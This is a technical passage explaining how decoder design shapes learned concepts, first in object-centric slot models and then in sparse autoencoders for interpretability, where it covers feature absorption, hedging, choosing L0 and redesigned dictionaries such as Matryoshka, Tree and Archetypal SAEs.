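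This explanation is plausible, but the test changed the reconstruction target as well as the decoder. In another experiment, varying the transformer from two to four layers made little difference. But slots with only 64 or 128 numbers could also cause a collapse to one or two slots. The outcome seems to depend more on the balance between decoder, slots and target than on the decoder's size alone.

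Even when the transformer decoder works, it can produce different concepts from a simpler mixture decoder. On COCO, its reconstruction error was 0.16, about half the mixture decoder's 0.31. But its score for separating individual objects was lower (34.1 against 40.5), and its masks overlapped better with regions covering all the objects of one class (39.7 against 30.9). It tended to put related objects in the same slot, so a slot might stand for "the people in this photograph" rather than for one person. Someone who chose the decoder with the lower reconstruction error would also be choosing slots that tend to group related objects, perhaps without realising it.

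Singh and colleagues argue that a transformer decoder removes the conflict between accurate drawing and separate objects. Their model, SLATE, uses one to predict a compressed version of the image piece by piece, and its slots still focused on objects in the seven datasets they examined. This is consistent with the earlier argument about copying from previous parts, because the first pieces of an image rarely reveal which objects will appear later. On COCO, however, the DINOSAUR researchers had to stop SLATE's training early, because with more training its performance fell to the level of a standard Slot Attention model, which found no meaningful objects.

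DINOSAUR's own transformer also failed to group objects in KITTI, a set of videos filmed while driving through a city. The researchers suspect that a high-capacity model can learn the expected layout instead of finding the objects, because the scenes are so alike. In 2024, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues proposed one remedy, which is to vary the order in which the transformer predicts the patches so that it relies more on the slots.

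### What a weak decoder leaves out

A spatial broadcast decoder gives neighbouring pixels similar colours because it receives the same slot vector and almost the same coordinates for each. This tends to blur textures and also affects which objects the model finds. Singh and colleagues call this problem colour bias. An object with several colours may be split between slots, and different objects of the same colour may share a slot. In photographs of faces, their mixture model often merged dark hair with a dark background.

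A better encoder doesn't necessarily reduce reconstruction error. On a set of cartoon faces, Singh and colleagues let each slot gather information from several parts of an object at once. This cut the squared error from 391 to 136 with the transformer decoder, but with the spatial broadcast decoder the error rose slightly, from 395 to 410. The slots could hold more detail, but the simple decoder couldn't reproduce it.

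Simple decoders also affect what the slots encode about position. In a spatial broadcast decoder, the coordinate grid is the same for every image, so only the slot can determine where an object appears. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ties a slot to one place and makes it unsuitable for following a moving object. The paper's model, SemanticSlots, uses a transformer decoder like DINOSAUR's, which receives features from the current frame as well as the slots.

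The researchers computed slots from the first frame of a video and reused them unchanged for the next 36 frames. The overlap between the predicted and true objects fell by only 1.4% with the transformer decoder, which receives image features, but by 19.5% and 14.7% with two decoders that don't. Access to the features mattered more than the transformer. When the researchers trained a transformer without the features, the overlap score on YouTube videos was 40.0 instead of 62.8.

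The frozen-slot test can't on its own establish Sabri and colleagues' conclusion that their slots don't depend on position. With frozen slots, a decoder without image features has to return the same masks for every frame, so it was bound to do badly once objects moved. The test shows that the transformer can find an object's new location in the current frame, but its slots could still contain the old location. In the DINOSAUR experiments, small networks trained to predict objects' coordinates from the slots did only a bit worse with the transformer's slots than with the simpler decoder's. So slots trained with this type of decoder can still hold a good deal of information about position.

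The decoder's extra information also causes problems. SemanticSlots may fail to distinguish identical objects in the same scene, because its slots encode what an object looks like rather than which object it is. It also tends to use fewer slots than are available, because the decoder can take spatial detail from the frame.

### Newer ways to divide the work

Another remedy is to store position separately. Akan uses a method called Invariant Slot Attention, developed by Biza and colleagues, which gives each slot a centre and a size as well as a vector for the object's appearance. It then converts image coordinates into coordinates relative to the object:

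relative position = (absolute position − centre) / size

If an object has its centre at 0.5 and a size of 0.2, a point on it at 0.6 has a relative position of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.5. If the object moves 0.3 to the right, the point is at 0.9 and the centre at 0.8, so the relative position is still 0.5. The appearance vector therefore no longer has to change with the object's location, and the decoder uses the separate numbers for centre and size to place the object in the image.

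In *Efficient Object-centric Representation Learning with Pre-trained Geometric Prior*, Le Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2024) look for a compromise between decoding slots separately and together. At each position, their decoder takes a weighted average of the slots and runs a small network once on the result, rather than once per slot. The weights also serve as the masks. This design reduced training memory from 24 to 6 gigabytes and slightly improved the grouping score on new videos, from 0.839 to 0.849 on the simpler of two datasets. But the models started with boxes around the objects in the first frame, so the comparison doesn't show whether the decoder could separate objects without them.

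Akan's SlotAdapt model uses a very powerful decoder, a pretrained diffusion model that generates an image by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, and small added layers supply it with the slots. A vector pooled from the slots carries the background and overall style, so that each slot can encode mainly its own object. A further loss trains the encoder and decoder to associate each slot with the same region of the image, which should make it less likely that one slot encodes most of the scene.

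### Detail that was never in the code

A pretrained diffusion model can draw convincing fur or leaves whether or not the slots describe them, but realistic output can have a higher squared error. Suppose two inputs, 0 and 2, are equally common and share a code. A decoder trained on squared error does best by returning their average, 1, which gives an average squared error of 1. A decoder that always returns 2 has an average squared error of 2, because its squared error is 0 on one input and 4 on the other. However, 2 looks like a real input, while 1 never occurs in the data. With images, the first decoder produces a blurred average, and the second produces a sharp picture with invented detail.

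SLATE's results on CelebA, a set of face photographs, fit this pattern. Its reconstructions were much more realistic than the mixture decoder's (34 against 161 on a measure where lower is better), but they were further from the original photographs (a squared error of 1,048 against 723). Part of the difference may come from the training loss, since SLATE doesn't minimise the squared error of the final image directly. Singh and colleagues describe the transformer as filling in shadows, reflections and hidden parts once it has information about which objects are present and where. A realistic reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the slots contain the details it shows.

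Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining classifiers by constructing familiar concepts*, propose a way to separate the decoder's contribution from the code's. Their method, ClaDec, trains a decoder to reconstruct images from one layer of a trained image classifier, which is kept fixed. If a detail is missing from the reconstruction, the classifier may have discarded it or the decoder may be unable to draw it. To distinguish these cases, they also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, but with its encoder and decoder trained together. A person then compares the original image with both reconstructions. Only details missing from ClaDec's reconstruction but present in the reference's count as evidence about the classifier.

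For pictures of handbags, neither reconstruction showed detailed textures, so their absence is not evidence about the classifier. The reference preserved shades of grey that ClaDec lost, which suggests that the classifier hadn't relied on them. The decoder's share of the error varied widely. For the last layer of one classifier, ClaDec's error on clothing images was 0.24 and the reference's was 0.038. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 0.16 and 0.12, so most of the apparent information loss there would have occurred even with an encoder trained for reconstruction.

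The comparison can also reveal details the decoder invented. In one CIFAR-100 example, which the classifier got wrong, the reconstruction from the last layer turned a Black girl with fluffy hair into a white woman. Two layers earlier, the girl's hair had already changed to a style more common in the training data. The decoder had evidently replaced what it couldn't recover from the classifier's layers with something more typical.

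Schneider and Vlachos also trained new classifiers on the two sets of reconstructions. At most layers, the classifiers trained on ClaDec's less accurate images did better, which is expected if the original classifier keeps the information that matters for its task. Three layers from the end of one CIFAR-100 network, for example, accuracy was 43% for ClaDec and 37% for the reference. At the last layer the order reversed, with 31% for ClaDec and 37% for the reference.

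The reference autoencoder is an imperfect control because its encoder was trained to produce a code that its decoder could use, and the classifier wasn't. If a layer encodes a shade of grey in a form that the decoder can't easily extract, the shade will be missing from ClaDec's reconstruction but present in the reference's, and it will wrongly appear that the classifier discarded it.

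## When does a sparse autoencoder with a linear decoder learn distorted concepts?

The decoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has very little capacity. It stores only an offset and a list of atoms, so everything specific to an input has to come from the code. This keeps the code informative but doesn't ensure that each latent stands for one concept. Even on synthetic data that suit a linear decoder perfectly, training can produce latents that have arbitrary exceptions or mix several concepts.

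### The equations and the sparsity rules

For an activation x, an SAE's encoder computes

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is the encoder's matrix, c is a list of constants, and σ is the step that makes the code sparse. Many SAEs subtract the decoder's offset b before encoding, as here, and the linear decoder adds it back to the weighted sum of atoms. Five of the seven designs that *SAEBench* (2025) compares use an L1 penalty, TopK's limit of k active latents per input, or one of two further sparsity rules:

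- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest numbers in a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the comparison across the batch.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It leaves numbers above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and a penalty controls how many latents are active.

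Suppose the encoder produces 5, 4 and 3 for one input and 2, 1 and 0.5 for another. With k = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers across both inputs, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one.

Using a linear decoder assumes that each concept is a direction in activation space and that the contributions of different concepts add up. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Engels and colleagues found concepts that don't fit this assumption because they form a circle in language models' activations, which a single direction can't represent. But the distortions described below also occur when the assumption holds exactly.

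### Absorption worked by hand

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "is the word 'short'". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so t never occurs without s. The activation is s for the word "sun" and s + t for "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

| Atoms | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | L1 cost of "short" | Active latents for "short" |
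|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |

The reconstruction term is zero for both, and the sparsity term is smaller for the second dictionary, so the second has the lower loss. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general one.

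An ordinary encoder can produce the second code. If the first latent's encoder weights are s − t, its activation is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". If the second latent's encoder weights are √2t, its activation is 0 for "sun" and √2 for "short". The first latent's atom is still s, and all the words that activate it start with S, so a reader can't tell from the atom or the examples that it doesn't activate on "short".

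Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, show that an L1 penalty also rewards partial absorption. If the second latent takes over a fraction α of the general direction, the L1 cost of "short" is

(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This is 2 at α = 0, about 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss. TopK doesn't reward partial absorption, because the number of active latents falls only when absorption is complete. Once it is complete, though, the SAE can use the freed latent to reduce its error on something else.

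Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed the effect with four ground-truth features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped responding wherever the rarer one was present. The two independent features were unaffected.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a collapse in the opposite direction, where one general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit occur together, and each has a component of length α that a shared "fruit" direction can't represent. With an L0 penalty, separate latents cost λk and leave no error, while a single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

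λ > α²k/(k − 1)

This collapse makes the reconstruction worse, so it happens only when the penalty is strong enough. For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The "short" example has no such threshold because absorption doesn't make the reconstruction worse there.

### How common is absorption?

The "short" example comes from a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short". Its atom points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the atom of latent 6510, but the latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

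Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

To measure absorption more widely, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise first letters from the activations. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's usual latents was active. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent, with an atom pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

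Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

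Later measurements vary widely. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 100. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 19% with BatchTopK and 27% with TopK. With BatchTopK, it was 15% on Llama-3-8B but only 0.7% on Qwen3-8B, and it isn't clear why. Paulo and colleagues report average scores between 24 and 36 for SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B, with a spread of about 20 around each average.

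First letters are convenient to study because the right answer is always known, but an arbitrary exception matters more when someone relies on a latent to detect something important, such as bias or deceptive behaviour, the examples Chanin and colleagues give. A latent for deception could look correct in every example a researcher reads and still fail to activate on a particular kind of deception.

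### Splitting and shrinkage

Splitting occurs when two or more latents divide a concept that a smaller SAE represents with one latent. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". The sparsity term can also encourage splitting. If uppercase letters have their own direction, the sparsity penalty on an uppercase L is 2 with separate latents for "L" and "uppercase", and √2 with a combined latent.

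Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, because the latents together still cover the concept. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues checked whether giving a classifier one more latent raised its F1 score for recognising the letter by more than 0.03. The F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges latents in a hierarchy, follows the same procedure. By this test, Jin and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs needed an average of 1.10 latents per letter, so most letters had not split.

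An SAE can also learn a latent for a combined concept such as "red triangle" while keeping separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A red triangle then again needs one fewer active latent. But neither property implies the other, so the SAE still needs both separate latents, and the combined one is a third. A wide dictionary is more likely to have a spare latent for it.

Shrinkage, the L1 penalty's pull on active latents, changes a latent's value rather than its meaning. Suppose a concept is present in the amount 1 and has its own atom of length 1. With an L1 penalty, the loss for this latent is

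(1 − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4, the latent is 0.8 instead of 1. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* use a penalty that levels off as a latent grows, so it exerts little pull on strongly active latents.

Removing the L1 penalty, as TopK and BatchTopK do, doesn't guarantee correct concept values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with three concepts in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. If the true amounts are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the opposing concepts mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly with the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the strongest concept look weak and misses the third entirely.

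This distortion comes partly from the activations themselves. The amounts (0.5, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produce the same activation, so no encoder could tell them apart. The problem disappears if opposing concepts never occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE recovers the concepts fully when they are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Real activations probably contain many concepts at once, in which case this guarantee doesn't apply. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for two concepts that share one dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a linear map whose negative outputs are set to zero can recover both almost perfectly, but a purely linear map leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

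### Hedging when there are too few latents

A wider dictionary allows more absorption, but a narrow one can distort concepts in a different way. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, and the concepts are correlated, a latent can lower the reconstruction error by mixing them.

Take an SAE with one latent and two concepts, f₁ and f₂, at right angles. Suppose f₁ occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and the rest are empty. If the atom is f₁, the SAE misses f₂ in a tenth of the inputs, and the average squared error is 0.1. If the atom tilts towards f₂ by an angle θ, the error is

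0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The minimum error is 0.07, at about 17 degrees. The best atom therefore contains about 0.3 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁, even though f₂ is absent from three quarters of the inputs that activate the atom. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 hardly moves this minimum.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also trained one-latent SAEs on other combinations of concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly, and the decoder's offset took on a small amount of f₂. When the concepts tended to occur together but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. With two latents, the SAE learned the correlated concepts correctly.

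The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers tested indirectly for hedging, in which a latent contains part of a concept that has no latent of its own. Giving that concept its own latent should remove the part from the old one. The researchers added 64 latents to each trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the existing latents' decoder directions moved along those of the new latents. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions and compared each SAE with a copy that had continued training without new latents.

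On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet links took the largest component from an existing latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with synthetic data built from 50 ground-truth features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The most common feature was present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. An average input contained 11 features, so the true L0 was 11.

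Of the BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, the one trained at an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. The one trained at an L0 of 18 still learned many of them but mixed others. In the one trained at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

They then built an SAE from the correct dictionary, also limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared its reconstruction error with the trained SAE's on 100,000 inputs. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the SAE with the correct dictionary had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch on larger synthetic data, where SAEs with nested dictionaries had the best latents despite poor explained variance.

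A smaller experiment shows that training moves the SAE away from the correct answer. The data had five features and a true L0 of 2, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. The researchers started the SAE at the correct dictionary but limited its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each took on some of that feature. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of it. Similarly, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

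### Why the correct dictionary is unstable

Suppose latent i is active with the value mᵢ, and the sparsity limit excludes the latent for another concept, j, which is present in the amount mⱼ. The correct dictionary then leaves an error of mⱼ². If atom i tilts slightly towards concept j, in the ratio 1 to ε, the error becomes

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

With mᵢ = 2 and mⱼ = 1, a tilt of ε = 0.1 toward concept j lowers the error on an input that contains both concepts from 1 to 0.63. The same tilt adds an error of about 0.04 on an input that contains only concept i. For small tilts, the benefit is proportional to ε and the harm to ε², so some tilt always lowers the average error.

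Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for a TopK SAE with one latent per concept, orthogonal concepts, no offsets, and an encoder that uses the atoms as its weights. If some inputs contain more than k concepts, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training by small improvements will move away from it.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. In the proof, all the amounts are positive, so a positive tilt lowers the error even for concepts that are uncorrelated or tend to exclude each other. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The decoder's offset may account for the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a missing concept. The latents then correct only for whether that concept is more or less common than usual when they are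 active.

The paper's simplest case also shows how close this failure is to absorption. One concept occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both concepts occur together in another 40%, and only one latent may be active at a time. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4. Changing the first atom to a 60:40 mixture lowers the error to 0.154. Pointing the second atom along the sum of the two concepts instead would lower it to zero and produce the absorbed dictionary from the "short" example.

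### Checking whether L0 is too low

If many atoms contain part of the same concept, they become more similar. For example, two otherwise perpendicular atoms of length 1 that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared concept's direction have a cosine similarity of 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the L0 that gives the lowest average.

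In the 50-feature data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, it moved to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active in an input. The right L0 therefore depends on dictionary size as well as the data.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. Most public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, and *SAEBench* recommends testing new methods between 20 and 200.

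The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms SAEs for language models, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The best L0 also depends on the concepts tested. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

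There may not be one correct L0 for a whole SAE. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU may help because it gives each latent its own threshold. In the synthetic data, a wide range of penalty strengths produced JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 close to 11. The L0 at the start of training also matters. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully learned them.

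### Which term causes which fault?

To separate the causes, one can compare the distorted code with a code that has one accurate latent per concept.

| Fault | Reconstruction error | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The same | Lower |
| Splitting | The same | The same or lower |
| Shrinkage from an L1 penalty | Higher | Lower |
| Hedging | Lower | The same or slightly higher |

The sparsity term rewards the first three faults. The reconstruction term rewards hedging, but only because the SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent everything. With a tight TopK limit, even absorption can lower the reconstruction error, as in the two-latent example.

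A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. A nested dictionary reduces absorption, but its small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Raising L0 towards its true value should reduce both faults, but it also activates more latents on each input, which makes the code harder to read.

### A penalty that compares inputs

An L1 penalty and a TopK limit both consider one input at a time. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the root of absorption, because nothing requires the SAE to use the same latent for the same concept on different inputs. Their remedy, Cross-sample Consistency Regularization (C²R), keeps the linear decoder and the sparsity rule and adds a penalty computed over a batch:

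average over latents i of ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here j is the latent whose atom is most similar to atom i, and ρᵢ is the cosine similarity between the two atoms, or zero if that is negative. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over the batch.

Suppose a batch has four words like "sun" and one "short". Without absorption, the first latent is 1 on all five words and the second is 1 on "short", so the sum in brackets is √5 + 1 ≈ 3.24. Absorption raises the sum to √4 + √2 ≈ 3.41, but lowers the L1 penalty from 6 to 5.41.

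The factor ρᵢ² makes the contrast much stronger. Without absorption, the atoms s and t are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. With absorption, their cosine similarity is 0.71, so ρᵢ² is about 0.5 and the penalty is half of 3.41, or 1.71. The factor also protects unrelated concepts from the penalty. When Jin and colleagues removed it, the SAE's reconstructions became much worse.

The results are averages over five seeds for SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 100. The KL score in the table is 1 if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it is as harmful as setting the activation to zero. OrtSAE is an earlier method that directly penalises similarity between atoms.

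| SAE | Absorption rate | KL score | Average similarity to the nearest atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.962 | 0.10 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% | 0.963 | 0.10 |
| Nested dictionary | 3.6% | 0.960 | 0.19 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction. It also lowered the absorption rate from 26.8% to 7.5% with TopK and from 14.7% to 4.1% on Llama-3-8B. Machine-written descriptions of the latents were about as accurate as before.

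Most of this benefit may come from keeping the atoms apart. OrtSAE achieved much of the same reduction in absorption, and the uncertainty range for its absorption rate overlaps with C²R's. The nested dictionary had even less absorption but a slightly lower KL score. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R could suppress distinct concepts whose directions are similar.

They did not measure hedging. Their main experiments used an L0 of 60 to 120, well below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same layer, so the latents may still mix correlated concepts. The check on atom similarity would be hard to interpret for these SAEs because C²R lowers that similarity directly.

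## What changes when the sparse autoencoder's decoder is redesigned?

Other researchers have changed the decoder or what it has to reconstruct, whereas C²R adds a penalty. The standard decoder treats concepts as a flat list, lets atoms point in any direction, adds up their contributions and gives each concept a single direction. The redesigns differ in which of these assumptions they drop.

### Nested dictionaries

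An ordinary SAE rebuilds each activation once, from all its latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and made several nested groups rebuild the activation separately, like Russian dolls. If the groups contain the first m₁, m₂, …, mₙ latents, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

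where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents. (A small extra term revives latents that have stopped activating.) The largest SAEs had groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

The first latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts. In the earlier example, the activation for "short" was s + t, where s stood for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. Suppose the inner group contains only the "starts with S" latent. Without absorption, the group reconstructs "short" as s, with a squared error of 1. With absorption, the latent does not fire on "short", so the error is 2. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, but this reduction outweighs the extra error only if λ is above about 1.7.

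Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that did not leave out names such as "Lily".

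On synthetic data built from a tree of known features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features, while an ordinary SAE absorbed them. In a probe-based test on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate for first letters was 5%, compared with 49% for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

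The decoder is still linear, so each latent adds the same direction whatever else is active. Martin-Linares and Ling point out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't ensure that the same ones appear in every training run.

### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. Researchers usually infer this from activity, treating one latent as another's parent if it is active almost every time the other is. *Tree SAE* reports cases where this inference is wrong. One latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included latents for particular times, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. Another latent was active on 20% of tokens without any clear meaning, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated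 latents.

A Tree SAE builds in the hierarchy by arranging latents in layers and assigning each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. It sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

A simplified case with one concept explains why both parts matter. Let p be the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the parent's atom, and c the similarity between that direction and the child's atom. If the two atoms are nearly at right angles, the best achievable losses are roughly

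ordinary loss = 1 − p² − c²

layered loss = 2 − 2p² − c²

If the child's atom matches the concept exactly and the parent's is unrelated (c = 1, p = 0), the ordinary loss is zero, so it doesn't discourage the mismatch. The layered loss is 1 and falls as the parent's atom moves towards the concept. But it is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept exactly, so the loss alone doesn't make parents general. Having several different children should help, since one atom can't match them all.

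The researchers compared Tree, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, using about 24,000 latents. For each parent and child, they trained a probe to predict when the child was active and took the probe's weights as the direction of the child's concept. A pair counted as hierarchical if the decoder atoms of both parent and child were among the five most similar to that direction. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than the other two designs, but they had an advantage because the researchers had designed their loss to satisfy this criterion. The probe is also trained on the child latent's activity, so this test can't show whether that latent matches a feature of the language model.

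Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on first-letter absorption, a more independent test, and reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback is dead latents, which never activate. These occur because a child latent gets little training when its parent is rarely active. Reassigning dead children to more active parents during training helped a lot in one test, but the researchers still list dead latents as a limitation.

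Interpreting a child's atom also requires looking at its parent's. In one Tree SAE, parent and child atoms were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.044 in absolute value. The atom of a "Monday" latent therefore probably represents what distinguishes Monday from other times, and the direction for Monday itself is closer to the sum of that atom and its parent's.

The comparison also included another design meant for hierarchical concepts, the one in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It uses matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time to fit what earlier ones left unexplained. It had the best reconstruction, but it showed more absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to describe.

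### Atoms made from real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wanted dictionaries that stay the same when the random seed changes. They measured stability by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. For TopK SAEs trained on the image model DINOv2, stability was only 0.54.

Their remedy is to build every atom from data:

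D = WA

Each row of A is an activation and each row of D is an atom. The entries of W are non-negative and each of its rows adds up to 1, so every atom is a weighted average of real activations. Any average of inputs along v also lies along v, so this constraint rules out the tilted pairs and removes the tie in the earlier 60-degree example.

With more than 100 million activations, W would be far too large to train. Fel and colleagues therefore replaced A with 32,000 cluster centres, C, and allowed a small correction, Λ:

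D = WC + Λ

These are the results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2:

| SAE | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Stability rose sharply and reconstruction was almost as good, but it isn't clear how much of the gain in stability comes from keeping atoms within the range of the data. The researchers standardised the activations first, which moves their mean to zero. Zero then lies inside the range of the data, so an atom can point in any direction the data span, as long as it is short enough. In their pseudocode, each atom also starts at one of the cluster centres, so different runs may agree partly because they start from similar dictionaries. The archetypal atoms are also much more alike, which makes them easier to match across runs. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions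 they are spread over, was 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK.

A stable dictionary could be wrong in the same way every time, so tests against known answers matter more than stability. Fel and colleagues made collages that each showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20 and trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for these images. They then checked whether a single latent could detect each object. Relaxed archetypal SAEs were right 94–96% of the time, compared with 81–83% for TopK SAEs. Always answering "absent" would score 56–80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is weak and the improvement is substantial.

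They also compared atoms with the directions that image classifiers use to identify each class. The average alignment for the classifier ConvNeXt rose from 0.17 to 0.56 with 32,000 atoms but fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with 512 atoms and the same allowance for Λ, so the benefit depended on a large dictionary.

The constraint only limits where atoms can lie. After training, each atom has a fixed effect, as in any linear decoder, and can be traced back to the cluster centres it averages, except for the part added by the correction.

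### Multiplying latents

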